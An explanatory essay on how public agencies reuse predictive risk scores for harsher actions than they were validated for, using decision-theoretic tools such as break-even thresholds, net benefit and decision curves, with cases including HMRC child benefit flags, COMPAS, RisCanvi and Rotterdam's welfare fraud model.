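# Predictive scores put to harsher uses than they were validated for

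## How a prediction becomes an action, and what counts as repurposing

Predictive scores are numbers or flags that public bodies use to pick out people for attention, such as children who may come to harm, people whose benefit claims may be wrong, and offenders who may commit another crime. Some scores come from statistical models fitted to past records, others from simple rules that compare two databases. Before relying on a score, an agency or its supplier usually validates it, which means checking its predictions against what happened. The agency decides separately what to do to people because of the score, and it can change that decision without changing the model.

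In the United Kingdom, the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used airline records to flag child benefit claimants who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. In a 2024 pilot, an experienced official checked payroll records for signs of a UK job before HMRC stopped any payment. HMRC dropped that check in the 2025 rollout, and the same kind of flag stopped the payment after a few minor checks. HMRC suspended payments at the start of every enquiry in both years, so the difference was the payroll check. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes both stages in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

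### The chain from data to action

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins with the data an agency holds about a person, X, such as age and criminal record. A model turns X into a score R, which estimates the chance of some recorded outcome Y, such as a missed court date. In symbols, R(X) = E[Y | X], the expected value of Y given X, which for a yes-or-no outcome is its probability. A threshold t then converts the score into a label, so that everyone with R(X) > t counts as "high risk". Someone makes a decision, D, which affects the outcome.

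There is often an intermediate check between the label and the decision, in which a person removes flags that are plainly wrong. Raji and colleagues call the agency's rules for the whole process the policy, Z. It covers which cases get a score, who sees it, how many risk levels there are and what the official may do in response.

A court's software might use the criminal record of a defendant awaiting trial to estimate the risk of failure to appear, then print "high" on a form. A judge reads the form and can release the defendant, release them under supervision, or keep them in jail. Nothing happens to the defendant until the judge decides. Raji and colleagues similarly argue that telling a decision-maker that the risk of some incident is 80% cannot by itself improve the outcome.

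How much a score influences a decision varies widely and is not determined by the model. One US state law requires judges to follow a risk score's recommendation or record their reason for departing from it. By contrast, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes and largely ignored it. An accuracy figure for either tool would have been the same whether officials followed every recommendation or none.

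A normal accuracy test covers only the data, the score and the outcome, plus the label if the testers set a threshold. According to Raji and colleagues, research on pretrial risk tools in the United States studies prediction, decisions and their effects separately: benchmark studies measure predictive error, laboratory studies look at how people respond to a score, and a separate social science literature estimates what detention does to defendants, often with no score in the data. New York City publishes an extensive evaluation of its release-assessment tool, but the evaluation doesn't cover how release decisions change with the score. Liu and colleagues find the same gap in predictive systems more widely: developers benchmark most of them for predictive accuracy, and nobody is accountable for whether the people concerned end up better off.

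### What the accuracy measures measure

The usual measures are easiest to see in a table of counts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to 894 women whose diagnosis later became known. The paper flags every woman with an estimated probability of 10% or more.

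| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

A false positive is a flagged person for whom the predicted outcome is not true or would not have happened; there were 164 here. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the prediction is right, here 414 out of 578, or 72%. It depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Nearly half of these women had cancer. With the same detection and false-alarm rates in a population where 2% had cancer, the model's positive predictive value would fall to about 5%. Many outcomes that public agencies try to predict are rare.

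Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. Among people given a 30% risk, for example, about 30 in 100 should have the outcome. ADNEX's calibration was somewhat off in this group, which had 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities added up to.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1; ADNEX reached 0.91. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when the probabilities are useless. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but put every woman far below the 10% threshold.

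Van Calster and colleagues say that good discrimination (the quality the AUC measures) and good calibration are not enough to justify using a model to guide surgery. At a cancer centre, ADNEX can help surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Elsewhere, it can help a doctor decide whether to refer the patient to such a centre. The table would be identical for both uses if the women and the threshold were the same, but it doesn't show that a false positive means an unnecessarily extensive operation in the first use and an unnecessary referral in the second.

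### Four kinds of repurposing

Repurposing here means keeping a score unchanged but changing the action, threshold, decision-maker or intermediate check that comes after it. None of these changes affects the AUC or the calibration figures, so a validation report can remain true and still mislead the people who rely on it.

The clearest kind of repurposing is using a score for a new action. Officials can use a score for the risk of reoffending to direct a person to supportive services or a court diversion programme, but they can also use it to support stricter supervision or detention. The best-known example is COMPAS. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that the firm Northpointe developed it to help corrections staff plan and manage cases, not for sentencing.

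Lowering a threshold subjects more people to the same action. The people newly flagged all have lower scores than those flagged before, so a larger share of them are likely to be flagged wrongly. Clinicians asked about ADNEX put the sensible threshold for advanced surgery anywhere from 5% to 40%. If a hospital lowered its threshold from 40% to 5% and the model were well calibrated, between 60% and 95% of the extra women flagged would have benign tumours. Matching rules also have thresholds, even if nobody calls them that. When HMRC's rollout began counting absences over the previous five years instead of the last 12 months, the rule could flag more people, much as it would with a lower cut-off.

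Sometimes the action and the cut-off stay the same, but a new decision-maker uses the score. Prison staff in Catalonia use a risk tool called RisCanvi, which is based on a criminological model of rehabilitation that matches the intensity of help to the person's risk, addresses the needs that lead to crime, and fits the treatment to the individual. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of several cases in which RisCanvi gave a high score, the evaluation team lowered it with reasons, and prosecutors then quoted the tool's original score in parole proceedings to oppose release. Catalan law already required a risk assessment before a prisoner's final release, so the link between score and release was not new. But the prosecutors used the score to argue for one side, without the correction that trained staff had made.

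Removing a check also matters, even if the score is as good as before, and the figures in the table above can illustrate why. If a second doctor reviewed all 578 flagged women and correctly cleared half of the false positives while keeping every true case, 83% of the women who went on to advanced surgery would have cancer. Without the second doctor, the figure would drop to 72%, and 82 more women would have an operation they did not need. A pilot that includes a check measures the score and the check together, so its results apply only to the two combined. In the child benefit case, according to the National Audit Office, the Home Office had told HMRC that its travel data could not determine residency on its own and was only a starting point for further enquiries.

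Real cases usually combine more than one kind of repurposing. HMRC changed the check and the look-back period together. The Catalan prosecutors were new users of the score, and their use of it also bypassed a human correction. The labels still help identify what the earlier evidence no longer covers.

### What repurposing is not

Scores also go wrong when nobody has repurposed them. Model drift happens when the world changes after a model is fitted. Raji and colleagues mention "zombie predictions", in which old data overstate present risk because agencies have since adopted measures that work. For instance, if a court starts sending defendants reminders of their hearings, fewer of them will miss a date, and a score fitted to earlier records will make them all look riskier than they are. Refitting the model on recent data can correct this. Refitting does not help when a score once used to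 offer help is now used to justify detention, because the model would still predict the same outcome and there would still be no evidence to support the new action.

A score can also perform worse in a new setting even when its purpose stays the same. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, had a reported AUC above 0.80. Liu and colleagues note that when outside researchers tested it on thousands of hospital patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all admitted patients. The score triggered the same action throughout, an alert to clinical staff, but the performance reported in one setting did not hold in another.

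Reusing raw data is also different from reusing a score, though writers often conflate the two. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who describes function creep as the repurposing of data collected for one purpose for new and perhaps unanticipated ones, as when target marketing tools are used to track terrorists. This raises serious questions about privacy and consent. But building a new model from old data at least gives someone an occasion to test it, whereas an unchanged score put to a new use already comes with test results from its old one.

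Simple matching rules belong in this discussion alongside statistical models because their flags are used in the same way. A rule such as "absent for more than 12 weeks" marks people for attention and has false positives and a positive predictive value, although AUC is less informative for it because a yes-or-no output provides little ranking to measure. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued welfare debts based on averaged annual income, used this kind of simple arithmetic. Leaving such rules out would also exclude much of what agencies use. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) cites the legal scholar Rashida Richardson's observation that many public-sector systems sold as intelligent are simple models built from hand-made rules.

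### Function creep

The older term for much of this is function creep. Koops (2021) observes in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year use the phrase, but that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because the system comes to do something different in kind, and imperceptible because no single step looks large enough to argue about.

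This is the basis for the claim that a change which looks linear is really qualitative. A reoffending score might first be used to allocate counselling places, then to set how often someone must report to a probation officer, then to support a decision to keep them in jail. Each step looks like one more use of the same number, but the person can refuse counselling and not jail. For Koops, creep differs from ordinary innovation in that people have not properly acknowledged the change as transformative, and so have not had the discussion it calls for. An agency that announces a harsher use and defends it in public has repurposed its score, but this is hardly creep in Koops's sense.

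In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that algorithmic systems "are built to be repurposed" and that creep is their "modus operandi" rather than an exception. A system that controls workers' access to company grounds can also track attendance or check for face masks, and buyers are paying partly for that flexibility. Kornweitz argues that calling one of these uses "creep" takes for granted somebody's view of what the system was for, usually the view of whoever already holds power over it.

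Kornweitz's leading example, face recognition, is general by design, whereas a reoffending score estimates one recorded outcome for one population. Still, a score in a file is easy to use for something else, and the range of decisions that reoffending scores already feed suggests that Kornweitz is right that repurposing is ordinary. The complaint that Koops treats function creep as a matter of a system's technical properties is less convincing, since Koops places it among policy spillovers, ratchet effects and slippery slopes, none of which is a property of software. Kornweitz also applies the idea very broadly. In one of the essay's cases, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals after the World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data firm Palantir, although no system had changed and Palantir had no access to personal data. The danger may have been real, but the case involved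 no predictive score or action based on one.

The disagreement mainly affects when an agency should start to worry. Koops's remedy, as Kornweitz reports it, is to assess regularly what a system is doing and, if its use has shifted, to make those responsible argue that the shift fits what the system is supposed to do. If Kornweitz is right that shifts are routine, waiting to notice one is too late, and the agency should ask when it buys the score which other uses are likely. Neither position gives any reason to think that the original accuracy test covers the later use, however common reuse is.

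## Why a harsher action needs greater certainty

A flag that is right one time in four can justify phoning someone but not stopping their benefit. In decision theory, how certain a prediction must be before acting on it depends on how much harm the action does if the prediction is wrong and how much good it does if the prediction is right, and the usual accuracy tests don't measure either.

### The break-even rule

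Suppose that acting on a true case does an amount of good b, compared with leaving the person alone, and that acting on a false one does an amount of harm h. If the probability that someone is a true case is p, the expected gain from acting is

p × b − (1 − p) × h

The gain is positive when p × b is larger than (1 − p) × h, which rearranges to

p > h / (h + b)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is 50% when b and h are equal, and 90% when a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct action does good. The formula has no separate term for missed cases because b already measures what the agency loses by leaving a true case alone. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reach the same rule, that the best threshold for a calibrated model is the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of one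 false positive and one false negative.

The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of harm (h) to benefit (b). If stopping a payment did twenty times as much harm as a phone call and twenty times as much good, the break-even probability would be the same for both. So a harsher action needs greater certainty only if its harm increases by a larger factor than its benefit, which is likely but not guaranteed.

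The benefit also depends on how well the action works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. The drug is worth taking only for people whose risk is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

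The AUC and calibration do not depend on b or h. Good calibration helps an agency trust its estimate of p, the left-hand side of the rule, but does not affect the right-hand side. Van Calster and colleagues therefore say that no AUC threshold determines whether a model is useful.

Flores and colleagues show that plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, treats both kinds of error as equally serious. In criminal sentencing, that means equating wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences, one of which is devoted to fairness and accountability.

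### One score, two actions

Suppose an agency scores 10,000 people, of whom 500 are true cases. The score flags 1,000 people, and 250 of them are true cases, so its positive predictive value is 25%. The agency could phone the people it flags or stop their payments. The units of benefit and harm below are arbitrary but the same in both columns.

| | Phone call | Stopped payment |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit for each true case (b) | 10 | 30 |
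| Harm for each false case (h) | 1 | 20 |
| Break-even probability | 1/11 = 9.1% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Total benefit, 250 true cases | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Total harm, 750 false cases | 750 | 15,000 |
| Net result | +1,750 | −7,500 |

The model, people, flags and 90% accuracy are the same in both columns. (A score that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate.) Stopping payments does three times as much good as phoning for each correct flag, but twenty times as much harm for each false one, and three in four flags are false.

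An intermediate check could justify the harsher action if it cleared more than 375 of the 750 false positives without losing any true case. Clearing exactly 375 would raise the share of true cases to 40%, at which the agency would only break even. HMRC's payroll check in the 2024 pilot was one such check.

The agency could also stop payments only for the people with the highest scores. If 60 of the top 100 were true cases, stopping payments to those 100 people would give a net result of +1,000. But the 25% figure is an average over everyone flagged, so the agency can't use it to work out how many of the top 100 are true cases. Someone would have to measure that before the agency used the score this way.

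### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical statisticians have a standard way of doing this calculation. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), starting from the idea that the probability at which a patient would choose treatment reveals how the patient weighs the two possible errors. Someone who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not below it, is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The measure, called net benefit, is

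net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of people scored, and pₜ is the threshold probability. If pₜ is the break-even point, the last fraction equals h/b, so each false positive counts against the score in proportion to its harm.

For the phone call, net benefit is 0.025 − 0.075 × 1/10 = +0.0175. For the stopped payment, it is 0.025 − 0.075 × 2/3 = −0.025. The signs match those in the table. Net benefit is measured in true positives per person scored. Phoning the flagged people is therefore worth as much as finding 175 true cases among the 10,000 with no false flags, while stopping their payments is as bad as losing 250 true cases.

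Using a score also has to give better results than acting on everyone or acting on no one. In the example, phoning all 10,000 people would give −4,500 and phoning nobody would give zero, and using the score to choose whom to phone does better than either. For stopping payments, the best of the three options is to stop none.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes 100 men with a raised result on a prostate blood test, 25 of whom have aggressive cancer. A new marker would send 72 of them for biopsy and find 22 of the cancers. It would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss three cancers, compared with a biopsy for every man. If a 10% risk of cancer is enough to justify a biopsy, biopsy for all has a slightly higher net benefit, 16.7% against 16.4%. If the risk must be at least 20%, the marker is clearly better.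 Whether the marker is worth using therefore depends on how bad a biopsy is, and can't be decided from its detection rate alone.

A decision curve plots net benefit against a range of thresholds, with lines for acting on everyone and on no one. The range has to be chosen first. The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues warns against reading the best threshold off the curve, because the threshold should depend on the harms of the two errors. In the prostate example, the curve stops at 20% because the doctors could not imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a higher risk. A curve drawn for one action may therefore leave out the thresholds that matter for another. For example, an agency that had tested its score for phone calls at thresholds between 5% and 15% would lack the results at 40% that it would need before stopping a payment.

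### How medical models fare when the threshold moves

The largest body of evidence on this comes from heart disease. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* began with a registry at Tufts of 1,382 published models that predict cardiovascular outcomes. A citation search in 2017 found 2,030 external validations, which are tests on data not used to build the model. One model had 94 of these, while 807 models (58%) had none. About nine in ten of the validations examined reported an AUC, but only about half reported any measure of calibration, so no one could tell from the literature whether using the models would improve treatment.

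The researchers then ran their own tests on patient records from clinical trials. In 132 of these tests, they could calculate net benefit at three thresholds: the average risk among the trial's patients, half that risk, and twice that risk. They counted a model as harmful if it did worse than the better of treating everyone and treating no one. The last row of the table combines the results for the four groups.

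| Condition | Tests | Harmful at average risk | Harmful at half the average | Harmful at twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 28 | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| Acute heart failure | 14 | 29% | 29% | 57% |
| Chronic heart failure | 28 | 4% | 64% | 43% |
| First onset of heart disease | 62 | 8% | 66% | 50% |
| All | 132 | 8% | 55% | 44% |

In 110 of the 132 tests (83%), the model was harmful at one or more thresholds. The models were tested on new patients, and the typical prediction was off by half the average risk, so some of the harm comes from the change of setting. But within each row, the models and patients stay the same and only the threshold changes. The last column is the closest to a harsher use because its threshold requires more certainty before acting. At that threshold, doctors who followed the model would have done worse in 44% of the tests than if they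 had treated nobody.

According to the review, even a mediocre model can help when the threshold is near the average risk, because many patients are close to the threshold and the model moves some of them to the correct side. When the threshold is far from the average, treating everyone or no one is already a good policy, and a miscalibrated model mostly adds mistakes. Recalibrating the models on the new patients raised the share that did no harm at any of the three thresholds from 17% to 66%.

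These harms were calculated, not observed. The researchers chose arbitrary thresholds that weren't tied to any particular treatment, and used whichever trials were available, many of them old. The percentages therefore don't carry over to benefit or reoffending scores, but the same mechanism applies to any imperfect score used with a threshold far from the average risk. Agencies that look for rare events and act severely on them usually use scores this way.

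### Staff capacity as a hidden threshold

An agency might not choose a probability at which to act. If it instead ranks people by score and works down the list until its staff run out of time, the threshold is the score of the last person they reach.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam officials ranked every welfare recipient in the city by a fraud score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. According to *reexamining benefit recipients*, the Municipality of Rotterdam's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the city set the number of people to invite for an interview each year. It stopped using the model at the start of 2022. Under such a system, a person's chance of being investigated depends on how likely they are to have broken the rules, how many others score higher, and how many cases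 the city takes on.

Limited capacity can protect people by accident. If officials have time for only 1,000 cases, they never reach the weaker flags further down the list. Automation removes that limit, which lowers the threshold for action without anyone deciding to.

Suppose the agency in the example automates its calls and now contacts 3,000 people, of whom 400 are true cases. The extra 2,000 calls reach only 150 true cases, or 7.5%, which is below the 9.1% needed even for a phone call. These calls do 1,500 units of good and 1,850 of harm, so the net result falls from +1,750 to +1,400. The agency might not notice, because the result is still positive and 13.3% of all the people it calls are true cases. If it stopped payments instead of calling, the same expansion would take the net result from −7,500 to −40,000. Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, grew in volume in this way after automation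 replaced staff checks.

Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that compete for a fixed number of places, such as intensive-care beds, from decisions an agency can make independently for each person. Replacing a home visit with an automatic suspension moves a decision from the first group to the second, because each visit takes up an official's afternoon, while suspending one person's payment doesn't limit the agency's ability to suspend another's.

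Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate how much of a model's net benefit a hospital can obtain when places are scarce, for instance when only three intensive-care beds are free. They find that the limit changes the best way to allocate the beds. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a service that can handle 20 requests from a population of 100. Some people ask for help unprompted, and a flag makes others more likely to ask. Flagging the top 20% fills the service exactly. Flagging 30% improves results because more of the places go to people who gain more from them, but at 40% low-value requests start to crowd out higher-value ones.

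Screening more people can still be the right investment. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares it with building a better model and concludes that better prediction is not always a social programme's greatest need. This fits the break-even rule when screening leads to help, because a wrong flag then does little harm, but it does not justify widening a system that stops payments.

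### Putting a price on harm

The numbers 10, 1, 30 and 20 in the example are made up, and an agency would struggle to replace them with real ones, because it would have to put a number on the harm of a month without child benefit or a month in jail. This problem is familiar even in medicine. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, says that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

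The usual reply is that every threshold already implies a ratio between the harm of a wrong action and the good of a right one. Charles Sanders Peirce published the equation linking the two in 1884, and it can be used to calculate the ratio from the threshold. Suppose an agency stops payments for 1,000 flagged people, knowing that 250 flags are right and 750 are wrong. It can defend the policy as doing more good than harm only if a wrongly stopped payment does less than a third as much harm as a rightly stopped one does good. The agency is acting on that ratio even if it has never written it down. Vickers and colleagues add that a model is no use for decisions without a threshold, because nobody would know whether a predicted risk of 40% was high or low.

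An agency doesn't need an exact break-even point to judge a score. In the 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues describe a urologist who, drawing on ordinary practice, would do no more than about ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. A colleague who is keener to operate might accept more, but neither would biopsy a patient whose risk is below 5%. An agency could similarly ask how many families it would be willing to cut off by mistake to stop one wrong payment. A break-even point of 40% means accepting three mistakes for every two correct stops. If a score does badly at every break-even point that officials would defend in public, choosing among them wouldn't change the conclusion.

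This reply is convincing that an agency can't avoid weighing the errors, but it doesn't show that the agency's chosen weights are fair. It also assumes that enough benefit can always make up for harm to the wrong person. Someone who thinks the state should never jail a person on a statistical estimate, however accurate, objects to using a score as grounds for punishment, and no value of h captures that objection. For such penalties, passing the break-even test is at best a minimum requirement.

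A single value of h also hides differences between people. A suspended payment may be a nuisance to a family with savings but cause a family without savings to miss rent. In the prostate example, the same person risks both an unnecessary biopsy and an undetected cancer, so a doctor and patient can weigh the two together. When public agencies use scores, the two kinds of error usually harm different people. If a fraud score misses a true case, the public purse loses money. If a reoffending score misses one, a future victim is harmed, and if a child-protection score misses one, a child is harmed. The person wrongly flagged bears most of the harm from a false positive and gets little in return.

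When a mild action is mistaken, the agency also loses something because it wastes staff time, which gives it a reason to care about false positives. The flagged person may still be harmed. The British government's fairness assessment of its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which looks for fraud in requests for early benefit payments, lists slower payment among the model's effects on claimants it refers for review. Lighthouse Reports found that in Rotterdam some flags led to a check of bank statements and others to home visits in which investigators reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors in people's paperwork led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. When an automatic penalty is wrong, the agency loses almost nothing unless the person appeals, so it has the least reason to notice that its threshold is too low.

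## Why a different action can need a different prediction

The break-even rule only works if p is the probability of something that matters for the action. When an agency uses an old score for a new action, p may be the probability of something else. In that case, raising the cut-off from 40% to 90% doesn't help, because it only makes the agency more certain of a prediction it shouldn't rely on.

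### Predicting the wrong outcome

A model can only learn to predict outcomes that somebody has recorded, and these often differ from what the agency cares about. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the example of ImpactPro, software that picks patients for a programme of extra care. The programme is meant for people with the greatest medical needs, but the model predicts what each patient's care will cost. Patients who have trouble getting care cost less, so the model can rate them as healthier than they are. The same prediction would suit an insurer drawing up next year's budget, because the insurer needs to know what care will cost.

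In public agencies, the recorded outcome is often something officials do. Reoffending scores commonly predict arrests, and the tool that screens reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts foster placement or repeated referrals. A forecast of foster placements can help a county decide how many foster families to recruit. The same forecast is poor evidence for removing a particular child, because a high score partly reflects how often officials have removed children from similar families, whether or not they were right to. If officials remove the child because of the score, the prediction will look correct in the records.

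*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example, taken from the researchers Prins and Reich, in which heavy policing leads to more arrests and also makes people resent the police. Resentment then predicts arrest without causing it, so a programme to change offenders' attitudes would not reduce arrests if the policing stayed the same.

Risk is also different from guilt or intent. A reoffending score doesn't show whether a defendant committed the crime in question, and a model trained to find incorrect benefit claims can't distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. Suppose 60% of the claims it flags are wrong, and one in ten of the wrong claims is fraudulent. Then 6% of the flagged claimants have committed fraud. Raising the threshold until 95% of flagged claims were wrong would increase that figure to only 9.5%, if the mix of fraud and mistakes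 stayed the same. Being unable to separate the two is a serious problem if the agency fines the people it flags, but hardly matters if it only sends them a letter asking them to check their details.

### Risk is not the effect of acting

Even a perfect estimate of the right outcome may not show whom to act on. Suppose an agency has the resources to act on only one of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Risk if left alone | Risk after the action | Bad outcomes |
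|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, supportive action | 40% | 38% | 20 fewer |
| Group B, supportive action | 20% | 10% | 100 fewer |
| Group A, harsh action | 40% | 45% | 50 more |

An agency that ranks people by risk picks group A and prevents 20 bad outcomes, when it could have prevented 100 by picking group B. If it later switches to the harsh action, such as jail time that makes people lose their jobs, it picks group A again and adds 50 bad outcomes. In every row, the estimates of people's risk if left alone are correct.

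Statisticians write Y(0) for what happens to a person if the agency does nothing and Y(1) for what happens if it acts. If Y = 1 stands for the bad outcome, the risk of leaving someone alone is E[Y(0) | X], and the reduction in risk from acting is

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

An agency can often estimate the first quantity from ordinary records. The second is harder to estimate because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by comparing similar groups of people who were randomly assigned to different treatments.

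Ranking by risk works when the action prevents the same share of bad outcomes in every group. If it prevented a quarter of them in both groups, it would prevent 100 in group A and 50 in group B, so group A would be the right choice. In the table, however, the supportive action prevents one in twenty of the bad outcomes in group A and half of those in group B.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compares the two ways of choosing people, using a 2017 experiment at the City University of New York. The experiment randomly assigned half of about 25,000 community-college students to receive texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The paper estimates how many students would have filed by the deadline if only half had received reminders, under different rules for choosing that half. Random assignment made this possible,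 because any rule would have picked some students who got the reminders and some who didn't.

| Who gets reminders | Share filing by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% |
| The half least likely to file | about 38.5% |
| A random half | just under 40% |
| The half with the largest estimated benefit | 41.2% |

Texting the students at greatest risk of missing the deadline did worse than texting students picked at random. Athey and colleagues think this is probably because students who were very unlikely to file were also unlikely to be swayed by a text message, while those already close to filing needed only a small push. Their best rule prioritized students with a middling chance of filing and captured about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, but they had no way of knowing before the experiment that this rule would work best. Targeting the students most likely to file also did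 well.

Risk can be a fair guide to who will benefit. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) reanalysed five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, and choosing people by risk tended to beat choosing at random, although the uncertainty was large. In the job-training trial, risk and benefit were almost unrelated.

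Sharma and Wilder also found that benefit is hard to predict. When the model used only information an agency would have beforehand, targeting by estimated benefit clearly beat targeting by risk in just one of the five trials, the one on class sizes. When they gave the model partial information about the outcomes in advance, to imitate a much better estimate, targeting by benefit clearly won in all five. An agency with little data and a harmless form of help to offer can therefore reasonably start with the people at highest risk.

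This defence doesn't extend to penalties. All five trials tested something meant to help, and Athey and colleagues found no sign that reminders discouraged any students from filing. A harsh action can make the predicted outcome more likely, as in the last row of the first table. Barabas and colleagues cite research by Gupta and others that found high bail, which often keeps defendants in jail until trial, increases reoffending in the long run. They also describe a study of released defendants in Florida in which electronic monitoring reduced new crime in every group, but least among violent offenders, the group a court might most want to monitor.

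### Risk under the old treatment

A score fitted to past records also depends on what officials or doctors did at the time. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the risk of death among hospital patients with pneumonia. Its developers hoped to find low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had been giving them intensive care and it had worked. Sending them home because of the low score would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

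Van Geloven and colleagues call this kind of estimate a risk "under current care". To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know the patient's risk with and without it. Estimating both risks is called prediction under interventions. It requires either a randomised trial or an analysis of ordinary records that accounts for why some people got the treatment and others didn't.

Adding a treatment to a model as another input isn't enough to predict what would happen if the treatment changed. PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes whether a patient takes blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes it, the model gives a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the estimate to 11%. It would be a mistake to tell her to stop taking the pills, because the medication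 is partly a marker for a history of high blood pressure. People on medication are more likely to have that history, and the model leaves it out.

A reoffending score can have the same problem. A prisoner's estimated risk may be low because similar people in the records received drug treatment after release. If a parole board sees the low score and cancels the treatment to save money, the estimate no longer applies. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers state which treatment decision a model is meant to inform and under what treatment its predictions hold. An agency could then at least see that a new use fell outside those conditions.

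### How an accurate model can do harm and still look accurate

A score can lead to bad decisions without becoming less accurate, so the harm may go unnoticed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen. Its main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, whom the model expects to live longest.

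But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The invented numbers below illustrate the consequence, using 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

| | Survival when all are treated | Survival when only slow-growing tumours are treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model correctly predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours had worse prospects. The centre stopped treating them, and 20 more of them died. The gap in death rates between these patients and the others widened from 20 percentage points to 40, which made it easier to tell survivors from those who died, so the AUC rose. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

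A harmful action can also raise a score's AUC, and a helpful one can lower it. In the earlier example, a score that separates groups A and B has an AUC of 0.62 if the agency takes no action. The supportive action on group A prevents 20 bad outcomes but lowers the AUC to 0.61, because it brings the two groups' risks closer together. The harsh action causes 50 bad outcomes and raises the AUC to 0.64. An agency that chose the action with the higher AUC would therefore choose the harmful one.

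Calibration is a better warning sign in the cancer example, since the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. But a model that improves outcomes will make some of its own predictions wrong, so a hospital should not hope for good calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated after doctors start acting on its predictions, then either treatment has not changed or it has changed only for patients to whom the change makes no difference.

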